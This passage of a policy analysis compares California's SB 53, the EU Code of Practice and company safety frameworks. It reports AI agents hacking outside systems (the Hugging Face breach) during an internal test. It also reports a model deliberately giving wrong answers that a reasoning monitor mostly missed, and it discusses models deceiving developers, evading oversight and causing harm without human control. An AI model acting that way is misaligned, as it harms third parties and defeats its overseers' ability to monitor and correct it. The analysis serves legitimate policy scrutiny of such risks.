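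The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups objected to the revenue threshold, arguing that small companies can build powerful models and citing the Chinese developer DeepSeek. These groups also wanted to weaken the bill in several other ways, but the governor's working group had used the same example to warn against thresholds based on a company's size. Legislators kept the threshold, but wrote that smaller developers might pose catastrophic risks in the future and that the state might then need another law.

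#### A single incident

SB 53's thresholds for harm are far below OpenAI's threshold for severe harm, so the law covers many disasters too small for OpenAI's framework. But legislators kept the assumption that harm arrives all at once, and made it stricter during drafting. In July the bill covered harm from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", but by September it covered only harm from a single incident.

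Suppose a model working without human oversight steals $10 million from each of 200 companies over a year. The July wording would probably have covered the thefts as one scheme with a total loss of $2 billion. Under the final wording, a court might treat them as 200 separate incidents, each far below the $1 billion threshold.

Legislators knew about slower harms. The committee's staff described how AI could displace workers, concentrate power and make whole industries depend on a few models, and called the possible effects on inequality and democracy "profound". The definition of catastrophic risk includes none of these harms. The committee lists the narrower definitions among the changes made to accommodate opponents, so there is no sign that legislators took the single-incident requirement from a company framework.

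The European definition is much broader, because an effect on fundamental rights or on society as a whole can qualify without a death toll or a date. But in practice the Code concentrates on its four named risks, and only manipulation comes close to the slow harms in the earlier examples.

#### The baseline

The working group also urged California to focus on marginal risk, meaning the danger AI adds beyond that of older technologies such as search engines. Both states accordingly exclude information that people can already get in much the same form "from a source other than a foundation model" (a general model trained on broad data).

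This baseline is better than OpenAI's fixed year in one respect, because nobody has to reconstruct the world of 2021. It also prevents a developer from excusing its model by pointing to a rival's model. But if a model writes instructions for making a weapon and someone posts them on a website, it is unclear whether the website counts as another source.

#### Release

SB 53 goes further than some company frameworks on internal use. A large developer must explain how it manages catastrophic risks from models it uses itself, including the risk that a model evades oversight. It must also send the state a summary of its assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. The committee reasoned that the most serious risks may emerge well before a model's release.

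The July draft would have made these assessments public. Now only certain officials can read the summaries, which protects sensitive information but prevents outsiders from checking them.

Incident reporting has a similar weakness. In July, losing control of a model counted as an incident if it caused death, injury, financial loss or property damage. Legislators then narrowed the definition so that loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. The Hugging Face breach injured nobody, so under this wording it would probably have to be reported only if OpenAI's agents had deceived OpenAI to get round its controls. The deception would also have to show a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and could not be something that a test was designed to bring out.

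#### Thresholds that companies write

Legislators copied this assumption more completely than any other. California's SB 53 requires a large developer to describe its thresholds but does not say where they should be. The state's attorney general can sue a developer that breaks its own rules.

That makes a promise more credible, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less. A company can clearly break a promise to stop a release if a model scores above 60% on a certain test, but it can hardly break a promise to carry out a "holistic" review. Both effects are limited because the fine is small for a large developer. At its second-quarter rate of revenue, OpenAI takes in $1 million about every 20 minutes, and bad publicity from a lawsuit would probably cost it more than the fine.

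Under SB 53, a developer can also change its framework, even to weaken it, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. In its letter to the committee, Anthropic warned that without the law, developers could face growing pressure to weaken their safety programmes to compete. In February 2026, a month after the law took effect, Anthropic withdrew its own promise to pause, partly because of competitors.

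### How the laws changed the frameworks

Governments also influence companies' frameworks. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 to meet SB 53 and the EU Code. The document covers harmful manipulation because the Code does, although OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework a year earlier.

The new document also has three tiers for loss of control, which has no separate row in the Preparedness Framework. A model in the second tier can do complex work about as well as an expert and reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI found that such a monitor missed most of Astra's deliberate wrong answers, and the tier's definition gives that finding legal significance. However, OpenAI had told the model to hide those answers, and it calls most of these tiers exploratory.

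OpenAI kept its own view of risk in the new document. For biology and cyberattacks, the second and third tiers closely resemble High and Critical. The procedures apply mainly to models that OpenAI has released, and "in some cases" to internal models that might evade oversight.

Every six months OpenAI will decide whether to update its safety report on its most capable models. It can skip the update if it plans to release a more capable model within a month. This saves work on a document that will soon be out of date, but people may keep using the older model, and the new report may not cover it.

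The law also influenced METR's templates. The August edition of METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a sample that companies can copy, drew primarily on the EU Code and secondarily on existing company policies. METR added SB 53 as a source in November. The August edition has a heading for "Estimated timelines to higher tiers", a kind of forecast that the three developers leave out of their frameworks. OpenAI's governance framework gives no such timelines either, but it is only a public summary of the version OpenAI keeps for European purposes.

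#### Two sets of promises

Anthropic, too, keeps its legal duties in documents separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. This separation makes sense because a company can experiment more freely with a voluntary policy if a court won't fine it for falling short of an ambitious commitment. OpenAI describes the Preparedness Framework as including practices that go beyond the law.

But the separation may also keep the law from covering the most important promises. California can fine a developer that fails to follow "its own frontier AI framework", and OpenAI has designated the governance framework as that document. The governance framework does not repeat the Preparedness Framework's promise to halt development when a model reaches Critical.

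The attorney general would still have two arguments. OpenAI says the two documents together describe its practices, so a court might read them as one framework. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever the developer makes them. Neither argument is certain to work, and a company could remove the doubt by including the promise in both documents.

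### Does the EU's research exemption cover internal tests?

The Code seems to reach well beyond release. Companies that sign it agree to base decisions about "model development, release, and use" on whether the risks are acceptable (Future of Life Institute, *Indicator Risk Governance*, 2025) and to apply safeguards throughout a model's life (Future of Life Institute, *Indicator Risk Treatment*, 2025). But the Code only helps companies meet duties under the AI Act, and the Act has an exemption for research.

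In October 2026 The Next Web reported, in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks*, that some lawyers think this exemption puts the companies' internal tests beyond the law's reach. Applied to the Hugging Face breach, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. The Act's duties for general-purpose models fall on companies that put those models on the EU market.
2. The Act exempts research, testing and development that takes place before a model goes on the market.
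3. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, and a research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage.
4. The Act therefore did not apply to that test.

The exemption in the second step doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions". The agents reached real systems, but the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and OpenAI did not intend its agents to leave the laboratory. The Act may therefore impose more duties on a company during a planned trial outside the laboratory than during an escape, which would be odd.

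The third step is more open to challenge. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part in the attack, and the exemption would be weaker for any model already on the European market. Models released later are a separate case. Kennedys' *Transparency, copyright, security*, a law firm's summary of the Code, explains that a company's framework should cover models in development and that the company should finish a full risk assessment before putting a model on the market. If the model had broken into someone's systems during testing, a serious assessment would have to address that.

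The exemption therefore looks strongest for a model that stays inside the company, which is also where the companies' own frameworks are weakest.

The question may soon matter in practice. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as December, after both disclosed that their agents had hacked outside systems. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their market access and impose fines, and it could use these powers if it rejected the companies' reading of the exemption.

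### Was it right to borrow from industry?

The best defence of the legislators is that they had few alternatives to the company frameworks. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy et al., 2025) compares five of these frameworks with international risk management standards. The standards have a clearer vocabulary and have been used for decades in fields such as medical devices. But they are often abstract and were not written for frontier AI, and the main standards body reviews its texts only about every five years. Company frameworks offered concrete thresholds and triggers for tests.

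Borrowing existing practices also made the laws easier to pass and follow. Companies already had staff doing much of the work, and it is harder to call a practice impossible when companies already follow it. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) argues that the Code gives developers a powerful incentive to adopt measurably safer practices. Even a duty to copy their competitors would be an improvement for companies that had published little.

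The opposing view is that governments have written one industry's picture of the future into law. Ziosi and colleagues found that the frameworks often leave their definition of risk and the reasons for their thresholds implicit. A law that requires companies to publish their thresholds, but not to justify where they are set, doesn't fix that problem.

These assumptions can also spread through people who are trying to improve them. Ziosi was a vice-chair of the group that drafted part of the Code's safety chapter. She and her colleagues recommend that developers set criteria for which risks to cover, such as plausibility, severity, measurability and immediacy. These are very close to OpenAI's own criteria, and a slow or hard-to-measure harm would score poorly on them too.

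"Little else" is also an overstatement, because SB 1047 was a detailed alternative that both houses of the legislature had passed. It would have required developers to be able to shut their models down, and would have banned releases that posed an unreasonable risk. Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it covered only the largest models and could give the public a false sense of security. SB 53 still covers only the largest models, and its duties are much weaker.

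Borrowing the industry's format seems reasonable on the whole, since the Code's treatment of manipulation shows that a government can do so and still add a danger that a company has left out. The narrow definition of harm is harder to defend, because the format didn't require it and an earlier draft defined harm more broadly.

California has made its narrow definition of "catastrophic risk" unnecessarily hard to correct. From January 2027, its Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, but not the definition of catastrophic risk. New York's new office can recommend changes to any part of the state's law, starting with its first annual report in 2028. California could give its department the same freedom.
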